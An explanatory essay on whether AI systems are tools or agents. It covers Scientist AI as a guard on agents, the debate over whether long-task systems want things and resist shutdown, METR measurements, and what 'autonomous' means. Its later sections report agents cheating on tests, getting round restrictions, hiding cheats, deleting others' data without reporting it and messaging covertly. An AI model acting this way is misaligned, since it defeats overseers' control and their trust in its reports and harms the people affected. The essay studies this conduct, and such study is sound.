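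The other requirement is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never adjusts or selects a predictor according to the effects of its answers. This should prevent behavior like that in LawZero's example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. A predictor that earned a higher score whenever events matched its forecasts would have the same incentive. Scientist AI's score comes from a fixed data set, so making a forecast come true would not raise it.

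A forecasting system has to allow for the effects of its own forecasts, because a published prediction can change an election. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking it hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely an event would be if the system gave a certain answer. They say that evaluating these hypotheticals accurately remains an open problem.

### Guarding an agent

A scaffold could use Scientist AI to check other systems, including Tom's booking agent. In the 2025 proposal, it would work like this:

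1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model lists plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "don't put the customer's money at risk".
3. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action breaks the rule on at least one of them.
4. If the probability is above a threshold, the scaffold blocks the action.

With a threshold of 5%, the scaffold would not pay the unfamiliar website. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the predictor in a similar role, checking an agent's plan to install a software patch.

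The scaffold can also check the predictor's answers by comparing the risk of giving an answer with the risk of giving none. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a certain procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer will lead to serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from 1/99 to 3/7, and the scaffold would compare the logarithm of that ratio with its threshold.

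### Beside Karnofsky's tool and the 2012 oracle

Bengio and colleagues say their design resembles the oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2012. It also has a lot in common with Karnofsky's tool.

| Property | Karnofsky's tool | Oracle of 2012 | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Options and their predicted results | Answers to questions | The probability that a statement is true, sometimes with an explanation |
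| Aims | None | The definition allows them | None, if training works as intended |
| Data | A fixed set | The definition doesn't say | A fixed set for each training run, with sources attached to claims |
| Effect on the world | People carry out its plans | People act on its answers | People act on its answers, and a scaffold can use them to block an agent |
| Main protection | It only calculates and displays, and people check the options | Confinement, or limits on its aims | Training that ignores the effects of answers, plus an automatic check |

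Scientist AI may be closest to the probability machine that Legg described in 2008. But Legg's method was fixed, whereas Scientist AI has to search for theories, so Yudkowsky's worry that a powerful search may find something dangerous applies again. Bengio and colleagues answer that the system's theories are statements about causes, and that a theory with a hidden agenda would need extra bits to describe and would probably predict the data less well.

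Karnofsky expected people to review a tool's suggestions. In the Scientist AI proposal, software does much of the checking. This helps when an agent acts too fast for a person to check, but people then have to trust the software that does the checking.

### The critics and the proof

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the safety bet "architectural" because it depends on directing greater capability into better explanations instead of open-ended agency. This bet can fail in several ways.

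The sharpest outside criticism of Scientist AI is about using it as a guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI, because a request could be hidden in a puzzle that the AI can solve and the filter can't. Bengio and colleagues had required the guard to be at least as capable as the untrusted AI, but the critics reply that it's then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all.

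The 2025 proposal answers partly that other people may build agents anyway, and a guard would still be worth having. Tom also needs something that books flights, which a system that only prints probabilities doesn't do. But someone could build a flight-booking system from Scientist AI and a scaffold, without using an untrusted agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has since moved the design in this direction. It puts any agency that a system needs into scaffolding code that people can inspect, and the predictor checks what the code does.

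They also answer the older objection that any capable system with a persistent goal, even the goal of accurate prediction, will start to protect itself and gather resources. Their reply is that the predictor may well learn to forecast how its answers would change the world, but training never rewards it for steering the world towards any result. To make this precise, they prove a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

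If we sort all possible predictors into groups by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem doesn't give values for R and C, so Bengio and colleagues argue for them separately. They argue that R is tiny because they consider only harms that take many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of each step in a plan. They argue that C is small because nothing in training pushes the model towards such errors. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a useful oracle is such a small target that a system must have a goal to hit it. Bengio and colleagues treat a harmful plot as another small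 target, and argue that training for accuracy won't hit it by accident. But the two targets may overlap. If the most accurate predictors tend to contain a planner with its own aims, training for accuracy will favour the planner too, and C could be large.

Another objection is that a network may contain information that never shows up in its answers. In the 2026 design, a part called the Explainer writes out the intermediate claims behind a prediction, and the predictor gives each claim a probability. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion will make these probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of what a network contains may be impossible to put into words.

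The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor, or inputs designed to trick the system. LawZero does expect familiar tricks to become much less effective. The system would treat an instruction to "ignore all previous instructions" only as the fact that somebody wrote those words.

By July 2026 the project had a mathematical framework and a safety argument, but the method for rewriting the training data was still a list of requirements. Fornasiere and colleagues say they are building and testing the parts at increasing scales. Until they have a predictor that is competitive with ordinary models, nobody can tell whether the separation reduces capability too much, or whether C and R are as small as they hope.

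### "Language models showed that AI need not be agentic"

People have made versions of this claim since about 2022. One forum user, whom janus quoted, listed the goals, utility functions and deceptions that alignment writers discussed, looked at GPT-3 and concluded, "I see none of these things."

By "AI", people who make the claim usually mean the network, and by "agentic" they mean having aims about the world. Many who reject it have in mind the systems that companies build from the network, and by "agentic" they mean carrying out long tasks without someone directing each step. If we drop "agentic" and say which thing we mean, we get two sentences:

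- A network can gain a wide range of abilities by learning to predict text, without any training that rewards it for the effects of its output.
- People can put such a network into software that keeps acting until it finishes a task.

Both claims are true, so much of the dispute was about words. GPT-3 is good evidence for the first, and Tom's booking system illustrates the second. The first claim doesn't rule out the second, or make the resulting system safe.

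Two factual disagreements remain. One is whether a system can be dangerous when the network inside it has no aims. The scaffold gives Tom's system a task and adds each obstacle to the text as something to get round. This is harmless when the obstacle is a sold-out flight, but when it is a security check, a likely continuation may be a way past it, because the training text includes many people getting past security checks. Developers also have a reason to give the system more freedom as tasks get harder. Bengio and colleagues accept that even Scientist AI could become part of an agent if someone kept asking it what an agent would do next and then carried out its answers.

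The other question is whether the network will stay free of aims. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* mentioned a short story by Gwern in which a neutral text predictor picks up agency and deception from its training data, without anyone instructing it to. The story is fiction, but developers routinely add reinforcement learning, and the o3 experiments suggest that this changes what the network responds to.

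The claim counts against anyone who thought that a machine couldn't write essays, program and answer questions in many fields unless it had goals. It is weaker evidence about machines that can out-plan humanity, which were Yudkowsky's subject, because GPT-3 came nowhere near that and developers have used reinforcement learning to make later models more capable. It also should not have reassured anyone about the products. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Many of those agents were presumably built around a network first trained to predict text.

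## Does a system that completes long tasks want anything?

By late 2023, people were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and asking when those who had predicted dangerous agents would admit it. Soares answered them in a short forum post that November. In the comments, several researchers argued at length over whether the models wanted things, though they mostly agreed about what the models could do.

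### A blender in the pantry

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, set feelings aside and said that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but Soares thought we might start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it, if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A good chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there whatever moves its opponent makes.

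Soares claimed that the models' apparent lack of wants and their trouble with long tasks, such as large engineering projects, were "two sides of the same coin". He argued that long tasks in the real world keep running into unforeseen problems. A system that switched to a new target each time would rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same one. Soares found this almost tautological. He also treated wanting as a matter of degree, so a system could want something a little.

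Soares needed two further claims to argue that such a system would be dangerous. One is that the system may pursue a target other than the one people trained it on or asked it to pursue. His example, like Turner's, was evolution. People ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and they went on to invent birth control. Soares said he was giving even less argument for this claim than for his earlier one. The other is that a system that excels at getting round obstacles will also try to get round an attempt to switch it off. If you protest, he wrote, "that's just another obstacle, and you're just another wrench", meaning a wrench thrown into its plans.

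### Christiano's new prompt

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had run a safety team at OpenAI, agreed that more powerful systems would probably want more things in Soares's sense. But he objected that language models already wanted things in that sense. If you ask one how to get X, it suggests a way, and if that fails it suggests another. If you put it in a scaffold that lets it act, it will often get X. But you can make it pursue Y instead by typing a different prompt. Christiano said that arguments about AI risk depend on systems having wants that people can't control or test for.

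Suppose Priya asks a system to book a hall for 200 guests. The table compares a system that pursues whatever its prompt asks for with one that has acquired a lasting aim of getting halls booked.

| What happens | Pursues whatever the prompt asks for | Has a lasting aim of its own |
|---|---|---|
| The first hall is full | Tries another hall | Tries another hall |
| Priya decides on a picnic instead | Looks for a park | Goes on trying to book a hall, perhaps while pretending to look for a park |
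| A colleague tests whether it follows instructions | Behaves as it will for Priya | May behave well until the test is over |
| Priya starts to switch it off halfway through | Stops, unless it treats the switch as one more obstacle to getting the hall | Has a reason to prevent it |

Both systems want the hall in Soares's sense, because both work around the fact that it is fully booked. Most stories about AI takeover require a system with a lasting aim, which only one of the two has. The last row is less clear than Christiano suggests in his reply, because a system might readily drop a target when given a new one and still resist interruption while it is working.

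Christiano wrote that most of the force of the case for danger came from "equivocating between definitions of want". People could define wanting so that any system which completes a long task wanted to complete it, and then say that a system which wants something will undermine tests and safety measures.

### Where "want" changes meaning

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. To finish long tasks in the real world, a system must get round many unexpected obstacles while keeping to one target.
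2. A system that does this wants the target, by Soares's definition.
3. So systems that finish long tasks want things.
4. What they want will probably differ from what people trained them to do or asked them for.
5. A system that wants something different will treat correction and shutdown as obstacles.
6. So systems that finish long tasks will resist correction and shutdown.

"Want" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. Up to step 3, it can mean having a target that comes with one prompt and disappears with the next, but from step 4 on it means having a target that belongs to the system and persists when the instructions change. Steps 1 to 3 imply nothing about where the target came from or how long it lasts.

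Soares presented step 4 as a separate claim, so the argument is not a fallacy if someone can support that step. The equivocation happens when people see an AI finish a long task, which is evidence for step 3, and count it as evidence for step 6. Soares's post made this mistake easy, because he offered step 3 in reply to people who said that language models didn't want things. According to Christiano, those people had never doubted that you could prompt a model to pursue something, and meant instead that the models showed no stable preferences and no preferences about their own training.

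### Asking again at every move

A commenter tried to close the gap with an older argument of Soares's, that a system that only answers questions can't provide a complete plan in advance because the world is too unpredictable. If a chess opponent has about 30 legal replies each turn, a written plan that covers every possibility for ten turns needs 30^10 branches, or about 590 trillion. So a useful answer to a hard question will be either an instruction to run a reasoner that reacts to events as they happen or a single step that people can't evaluate without the rest of the plan. In both cases people have to trust the reasoner, even if it is called an oracle.

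Greenblatt replied that you can ask again at every move. The system that answers may care only about giving a good answer now, even though the whole arrangement wins the game. He imagined training an AI to work on a six-month project by having a reviewer rate how useful each hour of its work looks. An AI trained this way seems more likely to want the reviewer's approval, or something close to it, than the project's success. He compared the arrangement to a short-sighted employee whose manager does the long-term thinking.

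He admitted that this might greatly reduce performance. He also said his reassurance would stop applying if developers did a great deal of reinforcement learning and most of the system's ability came from that instead of from imitating people or from deliberate engineering. There would then be less reason to think that the aims came only from the prompt.

### Should the definition include control?

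Kokotajlo defended Soares's wording, pointing out that the title was about wanting, not "hidden uncontrollable wanting". He agreed that arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to notice or control what an AI wants, but he didn't think the definition of "want" should include that inability. He preferred to establish first that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting, and then argue about whether the wants would be visible and easy to change.

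This definition is sensible and resembles Chalmers's practice of giving each sense its own label. It also makes Soares's main claim much less alarming, because a system that wants exactly what Priya typed now fully satisfies it. One participant replied that if this was all Soares meant, it would be better to show people language-model agents achieving goals, then add that more such agents were coming and that it would be increasingly scary if they wanted something at odds with what people want. Kokotajlo answered that this was almost exactly what he went around saying, and that perhaps they agreed.

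They largely did, though Greenblatt still thought Soares had claimed more than Kokotajlo was defending. The remaining question was whether future models would go on writing out their reasoning honestly, so that people could read what a system was trying to do. Kokotajlo hoped they would, but worried that as systems became smarter or went through more training, they might start to hide the parts that mattered.

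The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes later reviewed the post for LessWrong's retrospective on the writing of 2023, and thought its main insight was correct but not at all new. People worried about AI are relieved to hear that models don't try hard to accomplish long-term goals, but investors see this as a problem to fix, and if they succeed, there will be more reason to worry.

But he voted against including the post among the year's best, partly because so many commenters had misunderstood what it was arguing for, and partly because it ignored three well-known ways out:

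- The AI could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough for this to win when the two wants conflict.
- People could build the want in such a way that it never makes betrayal look attractive to the AI. Byrnes thought this was sound in principle but doubted that it was practical.
- People could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves, despite the commercial pressure.

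The first two block step 5, because the system wants something but doesn't do whatever it takes to get it. The third leaves every step intact but avoids the systems the argument is about. None of the three depends on the definition of "want".

### What each side expected to see

Christiano asked Soares's side to name a task that AI could not do before it started to want things. He suspected that they would choose something like going to the Moon, and would still be writing posts like Soares's after AI had made research ten times faster. He was also unconvinced by one of Soares's examples, writing a long series of books with foreshadowing. An author can decide what will happen, note it down and then plant the hints, and Christiano asked which of those steps was supposed to be hard.

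A defender of Soares offered a test that he had proposed elsewhere, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. If the model proposed something like Yudkowsky's idea, that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, that would be some evidence of deep and original thought. The test is hard to use as a forecast because it concerns originality, and nobody explained how passing it would show that the model wanted anything.

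Christiano expected a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations to be particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanied reward during training. He thought each new model would provide evidence about this, whatever the length of its tasks.

Turner predicted that AI could do long tasks "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. In practice, he expected most agency to come from scaffolds that prompt the model to plan, criticise its plan and try again, rather than from the model itself.

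Other commenters objected that "tool-like" was what was in dispute and that Turner hadn't explained how to measure it. Turner replied that a bet needed no formal definition and suggested polling AI researchers on how much a given system seemed to want things. But unless the researchers agreed on what they were rating, those who thought like Christiano and those who thought like Kokotajlo could have watched the same system and given it opposite scores.

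### How the 2025 book uses "want"

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the behaviourist sense of "want" in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the chapter "Learning to Want", they say they mean what an AI does, not whether it feels anything. As with the chess program of 2023, what matters to an opponent is that the AI plays as if determined to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Testers had it try to break into a series of practice computers, one of which failed to start because of a set-up mistake. o1 found a way to start the computer and obtained the secret file in the process. The two writers argue that training a model to succeed at many hard problems strengthens this kind of persistence, because persistence helps with nearly all of them.

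The o1 story illustrates wanting in the behaviourist sense well, but it doesn't show that o1 had an aim of its own, because the testers had asked for that file. In a separate chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will end up wanting something other than what its makers trained it for, again using evolution as the main comparison. This separates the two claims more clearly than the 2023 post did, and a reader can accept one chapter and reject the other. But because both chapters use the word "want", readers may still treat the vivid evidence for persistence as support for the claim about alien aims, which needs its own evidence.

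### Tasks of 27 hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how well AI completes long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The public models of March 2025 had reached about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

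The name "time horizon" is slightly misleading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can act by itself, since the AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is fixing a complicated program in which every repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

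That is very close to what Soares meant by a world that keeps throwing wrenches. So METR's results are decent evidence that models increasingly want things in the behaviourist sense, at least for the duration of a task. They also fit Christiano's picture. METR gives the same model more than a hundred different tasks, and the model works on each as it arrives. A model with one overriding aim that pulled it away from its instructions would struggle to score so well on all of them. It could still have such an aim and do the tasks because it expected that to serve the aim, and no score can rule this out.

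The exact figures are open to question. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

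The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

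If those comparisons are right, Soares could fairly say that the hardest part of his prediction is still untested, because he was writing about steering through a messy world, not about well-specified programming. But that makes Christiano's old question more pressing. The tenfold speed-up of research that Christiano mentioned may be partly here. Newsroom America also reports a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which is still far short of tenfold.

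### When the restriction is the obstacle

Tests of cheating are more relevant to step 5, because they show what a model does when a rule prevents it from getting the result. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, often by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the practical effects minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

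In most of these cases Claude seems to have been pursuing the task it was given. So the cases support Soares's picture of a system that gets around obstacles, and they show that some of those obstacles will be limits people set on purpose. They don't support step 4, because Claude didn't need a secret aim to behave this way.

Anthropic had earlier reported four more serious incidents, in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. These are weaker evidence about wanting than one might expect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, which was false. Attacking a target you believe to be imaginary is different from attacking one you know to be real. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity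 and found no other case as severe. That is reassuring, though in the great majority of those records the models probably had no opportunity to do anything similar.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security tasks with clear rules. All five cheated at least once, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) puts the cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1% of attempts. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying. It wrote and ran code that contacted services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

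That looks much like the o1 story, except that this time the model crossed a boundary by persisting. The institute warned that cheating doesn't show a humanlike intention to deceive. But most of the models didn't admit to cheating when asked, and reading their written reasoning didn't reveal every case. This bears on the second half of Christiano's requirement, that people be unable to test what the system wants, and on Kokotajlo's hope that a model's reasoning would keep its aims visible.

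Christiano's claim that people can control a model by prompting it also needs qualifying. The prompt did set these models' goals, but it was less effective at limiting what they did to reach them, even when the rules were part of the task.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 ordinary scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a very large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

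| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, but not wide enough to explain this gap. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and cheated least, so being good at long tasks doesn't by itself make a system disregard whatever is in its way. This is roughly what Byrnes's first way out would predict. The differences also count against part of Turner's forecast. The models faced the same scenarios, so much of the difference presumably comes from how their developers trained them rather than from the prompt or the scaffold. The UK institute also thought cheating depended heavily on training methods, not only on capability.

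A low rate doesn't prove good motives. The experiments with o3 suggested that reinforcement learning can make a model attend to what its grader prefers, and such a model might behave well here because it guesses that the graders want honesty. Those experiments are also the best support so far for Christiano's own forecast about reward, and Greenblatt said that results of this kind would weaken his reassurance.

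The evidence mostly supports Turner's main forecast, that long tasks wouldn't require one aim that persists across situations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which were built from six leading models and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In large networks, agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% if they didn't.

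A system with a fixed aim probably wouldn't change this much because of what its neighbour did, unless it was learning from the neighbour what it could get away with. That can't be the whole explanation, since most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". But the effect of the situation could last. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. So an agent can pick up a tendency from its surroundings and carry it into the next task without being asked. Such a tendency lasts longer than an aim that vanishes with each new prompt, but not nearly as long as the lifelong aim in takeover stories.

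### The argument without "want"

If we ban the word, steps 1 to 3 amount only to the claim that systems which finish long tasks are good at getting around obstacles. Everyone in the 2023 exchange could accept that, and METR's results support it. The disputed claim is that such systems will keep pursuing some outcome after people have told them to pursue another. None of the results from METR, Gray Swan or Vaid show a model doing this, and people can easily give the same model a new task every few minutes, which is modest evidence against the claim for current systems.

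A third claim, which got less attention in 2023 than it deserved, is that a system can treat a rule, a locked door or an off switch as an obstacle to the task it was given. In that case step 5 doesn't need step 4, because the trouble starts even though the system is pursuing what people asked for. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a security test and looking for ways to fool its scoring program. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A new prompt might well have redirected them, but somebody first had to notice what they were doing.

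Christiano was therefore right that Soares's definition didn't support the conclusion, and the people who cited long tasks as proof of hidden aims were mistaken. But the ability to redirect a system protects people less than his reply implied, because it works between tasks and much of the recent trouble has happened during them. The amount of trouble also varies enormously between different developers' models, and nobody would have expected that from either the claim that such systems want things or the claim that they don't.

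## What does "autonomous" mean in products, evaluations and laws?

Most people would call the agents that cheated in those tests autonomous. The agents worked without anyone approving each step and mostly without help, but people had set their goals. Companies, testers and lawmakers use "autonomous" to mean acting without approval, running without help or setting one's own goals, and they often don't say which.

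### Permission, ability and goals

A system can be autonomous in any one of these ways and not in the other two.

| System | Acts without human approval | Runs without human help | Sets its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot that drives around town unsupervised, but gets stuck at kerbs until a remote worker steers it free | Yes | No | No |
| A tax program that sorts a year of receipts and fills in every form, but files nothing until its owner signs | No | Yes | No |
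| A research program that picks which disease to study, but needs a scientist to approve each experiment and a technician to run it | No | No | Yes |

The tax program needs approval only because it lacks permission to act alone, so its owner could turn off the approval requirement in a settings menu. The robot needs help because it lacks the ability to do without it, and its owner would need a better robot to change that. Setting goals is also different from choosing how to reach them. The tax program may decide which receipts to read first, but it didn't choose the goal of doing taxes. This distinction blurs when an instruction is vague, because a system told only to "make money" has to decide a great deal for itself.

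### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018 (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018). The charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't define "autonomous".

In OpenAI's definition, "autonomous" most likely means running without help, because a system that needed constant help would hardly outperform people at their jobs. If the word meant acting without approval, OpenAI could build a machine that did every job better than people and keep it outside the definition by making it ask permission before each action. If it meant setting one's own goals, a machine that did all this work only on request wouldn't count either.

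The difference could matter because OpenAI promises in the charter that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Anyone holding OpenAI to the promise would need to know what counts as success.

Elsewhere OpenAI describes AGI without the word "autonomous". *Our vision for the future of AGI* calls it "generally smarter than humans", which could include a machine that only answers questions. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does not define AGI and mentions autonomy only as something users need.

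### Could a stolen model keep itself running?

METR's early work used "autonomous" more carefully. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system is capable of this to the extent that it can "autonomously" make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and switch strategies when one fails.

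The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each 12 tasks, which they thought were easier than the real thing. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to stealing a student's login with a fake email. (The student had agreed to this, and the researchers intercepted the emails.) The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt at the email task, an agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name.

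In these tests "autonomous" meant that the agents worked without help from their overseers. It didn't mean that they acted without approval, since the overseers checked many actions that could affect the outside world before allowing them.

The agents didn't set their own goals either. The researchers wrote every task. When a model refused one, an overseer rewrote the refusal so that the model seemed to have agreed to plan the task, then let it continue. This happened ten times in the email run. Kinniment and colleagues did this because they were testing what the agents *could* do, not what they were inclined to do. To test whether the agents would set their own goals, the researchers would have had to give them no task and see what they did.

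Their definition also didn't require an AI to be able to copy itself out of its developer's computers, because they wanted a measure that would still be useful if someone stole the model. A high score would therefore have meant that a stolen model could keep itself running, but not that it would try to escape.

According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic added a condition to its version of the test, asking whether a model could survive autonomously "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". A model could pass this test and still be easy to shut down.

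### How little autonomy the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly as systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this as requiring very little autonomy. A system has enough if a person types in data and the system produces an output that nobody specified exactly. A program that recommends a diagnosis to a doctor qualifies, even if the doctor makes every decision.

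This is a weak form of running without help, because it excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. If the Act required a system to act without approval, it would not cover the diagnosis program or most software that advises officials or employers. If it required systems to set their own goals, it would cover hardly any product on sale. The definition mentions "objectives", but the Commission explains that developers can write these into the system.

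The definition also requires an AI system to *infer* how to produce its outputs. This requirement excludes much more, because software that follows only rules written by people doesn't count. An ordinary thermostat presumably fails this test, although it can run for years without help or approval and is an agent in the textbook sense. Karnofsky's tool AI, which only displays options, would almost certainly count as an AI system. So the Act's definition doesn't depend on the distinction between tools and agents. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the definition differently.

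In November 2026 two groups that advise the Commission, one on science and one on ethics, used "autonomous" in a much stronger sense. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that they asked for better testing, oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, "highly autonomous" or hard to reverse. They must have meant more than producing an output from typed data, or the phrase would not distinguish some deployments from others. Since they also called for "meaningful human oversight", they were probably thinking of systems that act without approval. A rule based on their advice would have to specify that meaning, because the Act's explanation of autonomy mentions both independence from human involvement and the ability to run without intervention.

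### A consultant at level 2 or level 3

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines, and mentions the car industry's levels of self-driving. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed five levels based on what is left for the user to do. They illustrate the levels with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

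| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only before certain risky steps |
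| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision and does not inevitably grow with ability. A very capable agent may still have to ask before each step, while a program that can only do sums is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. OpenAI's Dots, which search and compare without asking but need approval for purchases, are roughly at level 4.

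Their argument works for permission but less well for help. At level 3 the agent may stop because the user wants to approve its plan, or because it needs a password that only the user has, and both count as user involvement. A developer can remove the approval step by changing a setting, but the agent still can't continue until someone gives it the password. And if a developer sets an unreliable agent to level 5, it will still fail, but with no one supervising it.

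None of the levels describes an agent that sets its own goals. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even a level 5 agent is doing something that a person or another AI asked for.

Other scales grade different things. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels, which depend largely on whether a person must confirm what the system does. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) that grades the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, whereas on Feng's the *user* is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A contract that required "level 3" would therefore be ambiguous unless it also identified the scale, for example by specifying "level 3, consultant".

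Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, gives "autonomous" another meaning. An agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation to act on their behalf that they can revoke. A coding agent that works for a week without contact is "delegated" rather than autonomous, because it works for a developer. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, wherever its goals came from. By this definition, most products that companies advertise as autonomous agents are not autonomous.

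### An email sorter and four companies

Companies also disagree about what counts as an "agent", mostly over how much the software must decide. Suppose a shop uses a language model to read each customer's email and choose one of three fixed scripts, for refunds, complaints or orders.

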